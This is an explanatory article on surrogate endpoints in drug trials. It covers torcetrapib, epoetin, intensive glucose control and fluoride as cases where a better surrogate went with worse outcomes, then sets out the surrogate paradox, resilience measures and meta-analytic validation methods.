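### Raising HDL cholesterol

One such trial stopped torcetrapib before it reached the market. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles to low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles. People with low HDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, even when a statin has lowered their LDL cholesterol. Genetic evidence was stronger than this correlation. *Obicetrapib*, a review of CETP-blocking drugs, recounts that people with a genetic CETP deficiency had very high HDL and less coronary disease, and that people with common gene variants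 that weaken CETP had fewer cardiovascular events and deaths. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, which was already an accepted cause of heart disease.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomly assigned 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib plus the statin atorvastatin, or to atorvastatin alone. The investigators had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years, according to NEJM Journal Watch, but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days. At one year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. But major cardiovascular events were more common with torcetrapib (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), and so were deaths from any cause (1.58, 1.14 to 2.19).

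Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg. It lowered potassium in the blood and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, the hormone that baxdrostat suppresses. Adler and colleagues found about a tenth fewer events for every 5 mm Hg drop in pressure. If that relationship also holds in reverse, the rise in pressure would explain roughly half of the extra events in ILLUMINATE.

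The investigators looked for a link between rising blood pressure and death among the patients but did not find one. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose systolic pressure rose more died less often than those whose pressure rose less. Barter and colleagues did find more deaths among treated patients with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate, but they chose this analysis after seeing the results. They could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. *Obicetrapib* attributes the harm to side effects of torcetrapib's particular chemical structure. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein*, torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so that effect does not depend on CETP. It is still not known whether this or any other side effect caused the deaths.

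Fleming and Powers object to developers applying evidence from one drug class to another. Statin trials had established cholesterol as a surrogate, and developers used this to justify drugs that alter cholesterol by a different mechanism and have different side effects.

### Correcting anemia in kidney disease

Healthy kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Diseased kidneys make too little, so patients become anemic. Their blood contains too little hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Epoetin and darbepoetin, manufactured versions of the hormone, raise hemoglobin. In early studies of severely anemic dialysis patients, these drugs reduced transfusions and improved quality of life. In observational studies, kidney patients with higher hemoglobin also had fewer cardiovascular problems. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in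 *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease*, recall that doctors were so sure of the benefit that placebo groups were considered unnecessary or even unethical in major trials.

Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006), in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, expected that raising hemoglobin further would prevent deaths and cardiovascular complications. Their trial, CHOIR, gave epoetin to 1,432 anemic patients who were not on dialysis, half with a hemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per deciliter and half with a target of 11.3. Hemoglobin rose by 2.5 grams per deciliter in the high-target group and 1.2 in the low-target group. But 125 patients (17.5%) in the high-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 97 (13.5%) in the low-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, confidence interval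 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

The evidence from CHOIR is not especially strong. The confidence interval barely excludes 1, and none of the four outcomes differed significantly when analyzed alone. Patients and doctors knew the target, and 38% of patients left early without having any of these events, many because they started dialysis or another replacement for kidney function. The safety board stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 16 months because the high target had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit by the planned end.

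Pfeffer and colleagues ran a larger, placebo-controlled trial, TREAT, in 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anemia. Patients on darbepoetin reached a median hemoglobin of 12.5, compared with 10.6 on placebo. Death or a cardiovascular event was about equally common in the two groups (hazard ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.17), but 101 patients on darbepoetin had a stroke, compared with 53 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.92, 1.38 to 2.68). In CHOIR, only 12 patients in each group had a stroke, and TREAT did not confirm CHOIR's excess of deaths and heart failure. Both trials found some harm and no protection for the heart, but the harms differed. Pfeffer and colleagues took the discrepancy as a warning against stopping trials before enough events have occurred.

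Fewer patients needed transfusions on darbepoetin than on placebo (297 against 496), and their fatigue scores improved slightly more. Pfeffer and colleagues thought that the risk of stroke would outweigh these benefits for many patients.

Fleming and Powers attribute the harm partly to blood clots, and TREAT supports this. Clots in the veins occurred in 41 patients on darbepoetin and 23 on placebo. Higher systolic pressure cannot explain the strokes, because the median was 134 mm Hg in both groups. High doses may also have caused harm. CHOIR's high-target group received nearly twice as much epoetin as the low-target group, 11,215 units a week against 6,276. In a later analysis of the trial, patients on high doses had more complications, while among patients who reached their assigned target, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. But patients who need high doses or miss their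 target may be sicker to begin with, and the trial did not randomize patients by dose or by whether they reached their target. It is therefore still unclear what caused the extra strokes, though the increase itself is well established.

### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors monitor diabetes with a blood test for glycated hemoglobin, the percentage of hemoglobin with sugar attached to it, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. People with higher values have more heart attacks and strokes. The test is also better validated than most surrogates. Fleming and Powers class it as a validated surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. The ACCORD trial (2008) tested whether lowering glycated hemoglobin toward normal would also prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

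ACCORD randomized 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, about a third of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The intensive-treatment group aimed for a glycated hemoglobin below 6.0%, using whatever combination of drugs was needed, and the standard-treatment group aimed for 7.0 to 7.9%. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, the groups reached 6.4% and 7.5%. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after about three and a half years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other, or roughly 5% against 4% (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The trial's primary outcome, a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death, was slightly less common with intensive treatment, at 352 against 371, but this difference could easily be chance (hazard ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04).

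The interval for deaths nearly includes 1, and later follow-up weakened the finding further. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* found no lasting difference in deaths from any cause. Cardiovascular deaths were still more frequent in the intensively treated group, but the hazard ratio had fallen from 1.49 during treatment to 1.20 (1.03 to 1.39). *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reanalyzed the trial, adjusting for patients who switched treatments, and concluded that intensive treatment reduced deaths. That adjustment depends on assumptions that randomization does not guarantee, so the original comparison still deserves more weight.

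The cause of the excess deaths in ACCORD is still unknown. Severe low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause, since it occurred in 16.2% of intensively treated patients and 5.1% of the others, but investigators could not explain the excess deaths by low blood sugar shortly before death, or by any one drug. In ADVANCE, which had 11,140 patients, intensive treatment also brought glycated hemoglobin to 6.4%, and deaths were 7% lower, a difference compatible with chance. A value of 6.4% is therefore unlikely to be deadly in itself. ADVANCE patients started at a median of 7.2%, compared with 8.1% in ACCORD, so they needed a smaller reduction, and only 2.7% of those on intensive treatment had severe low blood sugar. That seems to support low blood sugar as the cause, but in the much smaller VADT trial, 21.1% of intensively treated patients had severe low blood sugar, with no significant increase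 in deaths.

### Building denser bone

Women often lose bone after menopause, and their fracture risk rises as bone mass falls. In the 1980s the available treatments mostly slowed this loss, but sodium fluoride could make bone denser, especially in the spine. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues tested it for four years in 202 women with osteoporosis (*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*). All the women took calcium, along with either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo.

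Relative to placebo, bone density in the fluoride group rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 new fractures of the vertebrae, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 (P < 0.01). The counts alone aren't enough to calculate a confidence interval, because one woman could have several fractures. A third of the women left the trial before it ended. In *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial published with the results, Lindsay (1990) noted that most of the fractures outside the spine were incomplete, although complete ones were also twice as common as on placebo.

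A review of the available trials agrees with this one on the main point. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000) concluded that fluoride raises spine density without preventing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses increase fractures elsewhere.

The likely explanation is that fluoride produces more bone, but of poorer quality. It enters the mineral crystals and changes their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganized, like the immature bone that the body normally replaces. A scan that measures the amount of mineral does not detect these changes. Fluoride may also have strengthened one part of the skeleton while weakening another, since density in the shaft of a forearm bone fell by 4%. Lindsay wrote that bone mass restored by fluoride "cannot be taken as a surrogate measure for reduction of the fracture rate". The explanation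 is well supported but still partly an inference, because the study did not include detailed measurements of bone tissue to confirm it.

### Harmful side effects and surrogates that may not be causes

A treatment may improve a surrogate that protects patients but harm them in another way. Or the surrogate may only accompany good health, so improving it doesn't help patients and they still get the side effects. The five cases differ in how well the evidence supports each explanation.

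| Treatment | Harm that the surrogate missed | Does the surrogate affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Encainide, flecainide | Deaths established, mechanism conjectured | Unknown |
| Torcetrapib | Side effects established, their role in the deaths conjectured | Doubtful for HDL |
| Epoetin, darbepoetin | Strokes and clots established, mechanism conjectured | Doubtful for heart disease and death |
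| Intensive glucose lowering | Deaths observed, cause unknown | Yes for small-vessel damage, unclear for deaths |
| Fluoride | Poor bone quality, well supported | Yes for ordinary bone |

Fluoride is the clearest case of a harmful side effect, because bone mass normally affects bone strength. CAST cannot show whether extra heartbeats cause sudden death, because the drugs' toxicity would have hidden any benefit from suppressing the extra beats.

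HDL is the surrogate most likely to have had no causal effect on patients' outcomes. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot explain why torcetrapib raised HDL but harmed patients, because they would first have had to cancel an enormous expected benefit. That calculation assumes that the rise in HDL should have cut deaths by 75%, which is a lot to expect of any heart drug. Raising HDL could still have had a smaller benefit that the side effects outweighed.

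The later drug dalcetrapib raised HDL without raising blood pressure, but it still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* reports that evacetrapib was similarly disappointing. Anacetrapib modestly reduced coronary events in a trial of about 30,000 people, but it also lowered LDL, so the benefit may not have come from raising HDL. If raising HDL does nothing, that would explain why torcetrapib failed to help, but not the extra deaths, which must have come from some harmful effect of the drug.

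Hemoglobin is harder to classify. It might be a marker of health with no influence on heart disease, or it might become harmful when a drug raises it too far. Fleming and Powers describe an earlier study, the Normal Hematocrit trial, which gave 1,233 dialysis patients either a standard or a high dose of epoetin. In both groups, the risk of death was about 30% lower for every 10-point increase in hematocrit (the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells). Yet the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher in the high-dose group, even though the high dose raised hematocrit. Singh and colleagues note that this difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the trial showed no sign of the large benefit that doctors would have expected from the link between higher hematocrit and survival.

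## How can a better surrogate go with a worse outcome?

A drug can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still harm patients. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) and showed that it can occur even with a "strong" surrogate, for which the treatment affects the true endpoint only through the surrogate. The paradox requires harm, so a drug that improves the surrogate but does nothing for patients isn't an example of it.

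Chen and his coauthors assumed that the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint. Later work, including *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), requires only that the two be positively associated. The looser definition is more practical, since doctors usually have evidence only of an association when they adopt a surrogate.

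In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment may cause harm without acting through the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, or the surrogate may improve in some patients while the outcome changes in others. The differences are easier to see in causal diagrams, where an arrow from one item to another means that the first affects the second.

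### Harm that bypasses the surrogate

The diagram for this route has an arrow from drug to recurrence, another from recurrence to death, and a third directly from drug to death. In the earlier hypothetical, 50% of cancer patients die if the cancer returns and 10% die if it does not. A new drug cuts recurrence from 40% to 20%, but its side effects add 10 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. Among treated patients, 60% of those with a recurrence now die, as do 20% of those without one. The overall death rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%, compared with 26% without the drug.

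The drug's net effect on deaths is the benefit minus the harm. Preventing recurrences saves 0.2 × 40 = 8 lives per 100 patients, but the side effects kill 10. If the drug had cut recurrence to 10% with the same side effects, preventing recurrences would have saved 12 lives per 100, and deaths would have fallen to 24%. Whether a given side effect produces the paradox therefore depends on how much the drug improves the surrogate.

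Doctors treating patients on the drug would notice nothing odd about the surrogate, because those whose cancer returns die three times as often as those whose cancer does not. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol but also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, which is probably how it did harm.

### A common cause of surrogate and outcome

Here the diagram has arrows from the patient's general health to both the surrogate and the outcome. These arrows are enough to make the surrogate predict the outcome, whether or not the surrogate affects it.

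Suppose 100 patients are robust and 100 are frail, and a blood measure is high in 80 of the robust patients and 20 of the frail ones. Among patients with low values, 10% of the robust and 40% of the frail die. A high value raises the risk by 5 percentage points in both groups, perhaps because it makes clots more likely. Of the 100 patients with high values, 21 die (12 robust and 9 frail). Of the 100 with low values, 34 die (2 robust and 32 frail). A high value looks protective because most patients with high values are robust.

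A drug then raises the measure to high in all 200 patients and has no other effect. Deaths rise from 55 without the drug to 60 with it, 15 among robust patients and 45 among frail ones. An analyst who trusted the association would have expected 42 deaths, or 21% of the patients.

The extra deaths come from the 5 points that a high value adds to the risk of death. The common cause hides this effect but would not cause extra deaths by itself. If a high value had no effect on survival, 50 patients would die with or without the drug, and the surrogate would be useless but harmless. This example meets only the looser definition of the paradox, because raising the surrogate is bad for everyone.

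### Benefit and harm in different patients

The surrogate can also improve while the outcome worsens when the drug acts only through the surrogate and raising the surrogate helps on average. This can happen because the drug's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome both vary from patient to patient. Suppose that in 80 of 100 patients, treatment raises the surrogate by 2 units, which doesn't change their outcome. In the other 20, it lowers the surrogate by 3 units, and each unit lost lowers their outcome by one unit. The average surrogate rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, while the average outcome falls by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

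Multiplying the averages gives the wrong sign. Treatment raises the surrogate by 1.0 on average, and a unit of surrogate is worth 0.2 units of outcome on average, so one would predict a gain of 0.2. The correct formula has another term:

average effect on outcome = (average effect on surrogate) × (average value of a unit) + covariance of the two across patients.

The covariance is negative when the surrogate rises mostly in patients who gain little from it. Here it is −0.8, so the sum is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Nobody can estimate this covariance directly, because that would require knowing how each patient would have fared both with and without treatment.

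Starting values can make the problem invisible in the surrogate data. In this version of the example, higher numbers are better for both measures:

| Patients | Surrogate, untreated | Surrogate, treated | Outcome, untreated | Outcome, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Average | 11 | 12 | 10.6 | 10 |

A trial compares two separate groups, so its investigators would see only how many people in each group had each value. In the untreated group, 60% of patients reach 11 or more and 20% reach 13. In the treated group, 80% reach 11 or more and 40% reach 13. The treated group looks better at every level, and the investigators would see no sign in the surrogate data that a fifth of the patients got worse.

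### Conditions that rule the paradox out

The three conditions that Taylor and colleagues used to keep the proportion explained between 0 and 1 also exclude the paradox. In the form needed here, with higher values better for both measures, they are:

- At every cutoff, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients has a surrogate value above it.
- Among untreated patients, those with higher surrogate values have outcomes at least as good, on average, as those with lower values.
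- At each surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well, on average, as untreated patients.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let m₁(s) and m₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate value is s, and let S₁ and S₀ be the surrogate values in the two groups. Then

effect on outcome = average of [m₁(S₁) − m₀(S₁)] + [average of m₀(S₁) − average of m₀(S₀)].

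The first term compares treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate values, so the third condition keeps it from being negative. The second term is the change in outcome that the untreated patients' curve predicts from the shift in the surrogate, and the other two conditions keep it from being negative. For the toxic cancer drug, with survival as the outcome, the terms are −10 and +8.

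In all three examples, treatment improves the surrogate at every level, and untreated patients with better values do better. Treatment can therefore worsen the overall outcome only if treated patients do worse than untreated patients at some surrogate value. With the toxic drug, they do worse whether or not the cancer returns. With the blood measure, 30% of treated patients with high values die, against 21% of untreated ones. In the table, treated patients with a value of 13 average 10, while untreated ones average 13. A trial that recorded outcomes would detect the harm in each case, but the cause would be hard to identify because the blood measure data look just like toxicity.

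If a trial records only the surrogate, researchers can check only the condition about the share of patients above each cutoff. Older studies can support the claim that untreated patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, if the new patients resemble the old ones. But for a new drug, nobody has the outcome data needed to compare treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out more generally that researchers can test such conditions only in the earlier study. A passed test protects the new study only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome is exactly the same in both studies, which they consider unlikely.

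A failed condition is also hard to interpret, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the cancer drug added 5 percentage points to mortality instead of 10, treated patients would still die more often at each surrogate value, but overall mortality would fall from 26% to 23%. Yin and colleagues (2020) derived tighter conditions for endpoints with only two values. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes these tighter conditions as testable and almost necessary, but testing them still requires outcome data.

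### Principal stratification

Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value can mean comparing different kinds of people, as it does in the table. Frangakis and Rubin avoid this with principal stratification, which groups patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have with and without treatment. Their standard for a surrogate, as before, is that treatment must not affect the outcome of patients whose surrogate value it would leave unchanged.

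The toxic cancer drug fails this standard. Recurrence is unchanged in 80 of 100 patients, and the side effects kill 8 of them. But a different drug can pass it and cause just as many deaths. Suppose the side effects strike only the patients in whom the drug prevents a recurrence, perhaps because both require the drug to bind to the same tissue:

| Patients | Recurrence, no drug | Recurrence, drug | Deaths, no drug | Deaths, drug |
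|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | Yes | No | 10 | 12 |
| 60 | No | No | 6 | 6 |
| Total of 100 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 28 |

The drug doesn't affect deaths in the groups whose recurrence stays the same, so recurrence qualifies as a surrogate. Deaths still rise from 26 to 28 because the standard doesn't limit what happens to patients whose recurrence changes.

Requiring that patients whose surrogate improves do no worse is not enough to exclude the paradox. In the example with 80 and 20 patients, treatment doesn't affect the outcome of those whose surrogate rises, and it harms those whose surrogate falls. The surrogate and the outcome therefore never move in opposite directions for any one patient, yet their average changes still have opposite signs. One must also assume that treatment worsens nobody's surrogate. Together these requirements exclude the paradox, because no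 group is left in which the outcome gets worse. But a trial cannot confirm them directly, because they concern each patient's results both with and without treatment, and investigators see only one of the two.

Researchers usually get around this by assuming something about how a patient's results with treatment relate to the same patient's results without it. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the worst case. They consider a range of relationships that the trial data allow, and look for the transformation of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects under the least favorable one. Their score is the reduction in squared error compared with ignoring the surrogate:

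score = average of (effect on outcome)² − average of (effect on outcome − effect on transformed surrogate)².

Ignoring the surrogate gives a score of zero. If no transformation scores above zero in the worst case, the data are not enough to justify relying on the surrogate, though it might still be a good one.

A positive worst-case score guarantees that the two effects tend to go together in individual patients, but only in the sense that their product is positive on average. In the example with 80 and 20 patients, the average product is 0.8 × (2 × 0) + 0.2 × (−3 × −3) = 1.8, yet the surrogate rises on average and the outcome falls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not by itself rule out the paradox in averages, and they add conditions that do. They also extend the method to a new population, assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics at the start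 would respond the same way in both. This extension covers a trial whose patients were younger than those who will get the drug, but not a drug with a new side effect.

### How much drift reverses the sign?

The relationship between surrogate and outcome may differ in the next study, so it helps to know how much it could change before the predicted benefit became a harm. Hsiao and colleagues calculate this from one earlier study that measured both endpoints and a new one that measured only the surrogate. They estimate the curves m₁ and m₀ from the earlier study, then generate many random variations around each. For each pair of altered curves, they use the new study's surrogate values to predict outcomes, and subtract the control average from the treatment average. Doing this for, say, 500 pairs gives a distribution of possible treatment effects on the outcome.

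Three measures summarize the distribution of simulated effects. The resilience probability is the share of effects that are harmful, so despite its name, a high value is bad. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the effects, such as the 10th, and a bound above zero means few simulations show harm. The resilience set contains every amount of drift for which the bound is at least zero.

A simplified version with the cancer example shows how the method behaves. Suppose an earlier trial found death rates of 50% with a recurrence and 10% without, in both groups, and a new drug cuts recurrence from 40% to 20%. The predicted benefit is 8 points. Now let each of the four death rates drift independently in the new trial, with a standard deviation of σ points. The predicted benefit then has a standard deviation of

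σ × √(0.2² + 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.1σ.

If the drift follows a bell curve, the chance that the drug increases deaths is under 1% when σ = 3 and about 7% when σ = 5. The 10th percentile stays above zero as long as σ is below about 5.7, so the resilience set is every σ up to that value.

The chance of harm also depends on whether the death rates within each group rise and fall together. A side effect that affects all treated patients, for example, raises both of their death rates. If the rates within each group do rise and fall together, the chance of harm at σ = 5 is about 13% instead of 7%. In one of the versions Hsiao and colleagues propose, a second parameter controls this by setting how far a deviation at one surrogate value carries over to neighboring values. The others build the deviations from polynomials or from sine and cosine waves.

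The method assumes that both studies randomized their patients, that the true curves in the new study belong to the chosen family, and that the old curves are the right center for them. The last assumption makes harmful and helpful drift equally likely, which is optimistic for a drug whose side effects nobody has studied yet. The user must also supply the amount of drift, since a single earlier study can't show how much such curves vary between studies. The resilience set is therefore the most useful of the three measures, because doctors can debate whether a drift of 6 points is plausible without first agreeing on a probability.

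Researchers can use data from several earlier trials to estimate the probability that the next trial will combine a better surrogate with a worse outcome. Elliott and colleagues (2015) do this by assuming that treatment effects on the surrogate and the outcome vary across trials along a two-dimensional bell curve, which they fit to the earlier trials. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, who extended the method so that the risk can differ between types of patient, point out that a strong correlation between the two effects does not guarantee a small probability. Suppose treatments in past trials improved the outcome by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the effect on the surrogate. If the effect on the surrogate in the next trial equals the past average, the chance that the treatment worsens the outcome is about 25%. With an average improvement of 3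 and a correlation of only 0.3, that chance is below 0.1%.

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, combined the two approaches by keeping the flexible curves but estimating the amount of drift from how much the curves varied across earlier studies. In simulations with ten earlier studies of 200 patients each, the estimated chance of the paradox was close to the truth on average. For example, it averaged 76% where the true chance was 77%, and 8% where the true chance was 8%. The estimates depended heavily on the shape of the central curve, and in the 8% case, forcing that curve to be a straight line raised the average estimate to 84%. The simulations drew their data from the kind of random curves that the method assumes, which Hsiao and Parast call a rather strong assumption about real studies.

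Their real example is much less conclusive. It uses a trial in which 198 psychiatrists treated schizophrenia patients with risperidone or haloperidol. The true endpoint was improvement on a 30-item symptom scale, and the surrogate was improvement on a shorter, 18-item scale. Hsiao and Parast counted each of the 28 psychiatrists who had at least six patients per drug as a separate study, and set two of these studies aside as tests. In one, risperidone did better on the short scale and worse on the long one, and the method gave a resilience probability of 0.15. In the other, risperidone did better on both, and the probability was 0.02.

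The estimates are in the right order, but their standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An estimate of 0.15 would have reassured many people, even though the signs disagreed in that case. This psychiatrist's patients may not have been a real instance of the paradox, since the signs can differ by chance in such small groups.

Estimating the drift from past studies works best when the next treatment resembles the earlier ones. If none of the earlier drugs caused fatal heart rhythms, as encainide and flecainide probably did in CAST, we can't use the variation among their trials to estimate how many deaths such a side effect would add.

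## How do several trials together test a surrogate?

Suppose a drug raises a blood measure by 4 points and improves patients' daily functioning by 2 points on a 100-point scale. A second drug that raises the same measure by 8 points might improve functioning by 4 points, by 2 points, or not at all. The first trial is compatible with all three results. A single trial gives only one pair of effects, however many patients it enrolls, and a line of any slope can pass through one point. Using the relative effect to choose a line means assuming that the ratio between the two effects is constant. To check that assumption, researchers need trials in which treatments moved the surrogate by different amounts.

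### The two-stage model

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) treats each trial as one point on a graph to estimate the trial-level association, which is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint across trials.

They begin by estimating both effects in every trial. Let Z be 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. For the patients in trial i, the surrogate S and the true endpoint T are

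S = μSᵢ + αᵢZ + eS

T = μTᵢ + βᵢZ + eT.

The two μ terms are the averages in the comparison group, αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate, and βᵢ is the effect on the true endpoint. The e terms are the distances between a patient's own values and the average of that patient's group. In the second stage, the researchers fit a line through the pairs of effects, one pair per trial:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + uᵢ.

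Here uᵢ is the part of the effect on the true endpoint that the line does not predict. A fuller version adds μSᵢ as a second predictor, in case a treatment works differently in trials whose patients started out sicker.

Each stage gives its own measure of how good the surrogate is:

individual-level R² = (correlation between eS and eT)²

trial-level R² = 1 − (variance of uᵢ / variance of βᵢ).

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in the effect on the true endpoint that is explained by the effect on the surrogate. It equals 1 if every trial lies exactly on the regression line. Unlike the usual version of the Prentice criteria, the method doesn't require a significant effect on either endpoint, but the effects must vary between trials.

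The next table gives the results of ten invented trials, five for each of two drug families. Both families raise the blood measure by the same amounts.

| Effect on the blood measure | Effect on functioning, family A | Effect on functioning, family B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose that in all ten trials, the blood measure and functioning have a correlation of 0.9 among patients in the same group, perhaps because healthier patients score higher on both. The individual-level R² would then be 0.81 for both families, but the trial-level R² is 0.93 for family A and 0.005 for family B. For a new drug in family A that raises the blood measure by 7 points, the predicted improvement in functioning is 3.7 points. For family B, the fitted line is almost flat, so the predicted improvement is between 3.6 and 4.0 points for any change in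 the blood measure within the table's range.

The two measures can differ this much because researchers calculate the individual-level R² by subtracting each group's average from its patients' values and correlating what remains. The subtraction removes the treatment effects, so the individual-level R² would be 0.81 whatever numbers were in the table.

Tumor shrinkage is a real example. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of trials in which patients whose tumors shrank lived significantly longer, and the treatments had highly significant effects on shrinkage. But those effects were very poorly correlated with the treatments' effects on survival.

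The 2000 paper calls a surrogate valid only if both R² values are close enough to 1, but it doesn't say how close. It requires a high individual-level R² on the grounds that this makes a causal link between the endpoints likely. That inference is too strong, since a common cause could also produce a high value. Only the trial-level R² bears directly on judging treatments.

### Ovarian cancer and failing eyesight

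Most diseases have too few trials for this method. For advanced ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues had the individual records of 1,194 patients from four trials. All four compared a pair of chemotherapy drugs with the same pair plus a third. Four trials are too few to fit the model, so the researchers divided the two larger ones by treatment center, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the true endpoint was survival time, both on a logarithmic scale.

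The R² across units was 0.94, and the individual-level R² was 0.89. The researchers also used the centers of the two larger trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. In one, the predicted increase in survival with the third drug, based on its effect on progression, was about 19%, and the observed increase was 15%. In the other, the prediction was about 11% and the result 3%. The predictions were close to the results, but so uncertain that none differed significantly from zero. Buyse and colleagues concluded that time to progression could replace survival in such trials. They expected this to save only a modest amount of time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

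The figure of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because all 50 units compared the same two treatments. Much of the variation between centers must therefore be chance, especially in the small ones. In a center with 17 patients, for example, the estimated effect on log time to progression was −0.58, with a standard error of 0.33. The researchers also fitted a model that separates chance from real variation between units. It gave a similar R² of 0.95, but the standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098.

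Their other example was the trial of interferon for macular degeneration, this time with the change in visual acuity as a continuous measure. The surrogate was the change at six months and the true endpoint was the change at one year. The 190 patients came from 36 centers, with 2 to 18 in each. The R² across centers was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low and rejected the surrogate, whereas the analysis of the trial as a single unit had been inconclusive. The individual-level R² supports that verdict well enough, since it uses data from all the patients, but centers with as few as two patients provide little information about the trial-level association.

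### Twenty trials in colorectal cancer

The 2008 study used 20 whole trials as its units. Ten trials, with 10,255 patients, tested treatments for early colorectal cancer, which surgeons can remove. Their candidate surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The other ten, with 3,089 patients, tested treatments for advanced cancer. Their candidate surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. The true endpoint for both groups was overall survival, the time until death from any cause.

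Buyse and colleagues measured each treatment effect as the logarithm of a hazard ratio (HR), and fitted a separate line for each stage of the disease:

early: log HR for death = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR for recurrence or death

advanced: log HR for death = 0.03 + 0.81 × log HR for progression or death.

So for early cancer, a treatment's effect on survival was almost as large as its effect on disease-free survival. For advanced cancer it was about a fifth smaller. The correlation between the two effects across trials was 0.94 for early cancer and 0.99 for advanced cancer, which makes the trial-level R² about 0.88 and 0.98.

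A company cannot work out from these figures alone how well its drug must do on the surrogate. For this reason, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) found the trial-level R² hard to interpret and proposed a more practical measure in *Surrogate threshold effect*. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. Researchers find it by drawing 95% prediction limits around the fitted line, which mark the range where a new trial's effect on the true endpoint should fall. The threshold is the size of surrogate effect at which this range stops including zero.

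For the invented drugs of family A, the threshold is about 3.4 points on the blood measure. A new drug that raises the measure by 5 points should improve functioning at least slightly, but one that raises it by 3 points may do nothing. Family B has no threshold because its prediction limits are so wide that they include zero however much a drug raises the measure.

| | Early cancer | Advanced cancer | Advanced cancer, one trial removed |
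|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between patients' two endpoints | 0.96 | 0.82 | not given |
| Correlation between treatment effects (95% confidence interval) | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.01) | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.04) |
| Surrogate threshold effect (hazard ratio) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

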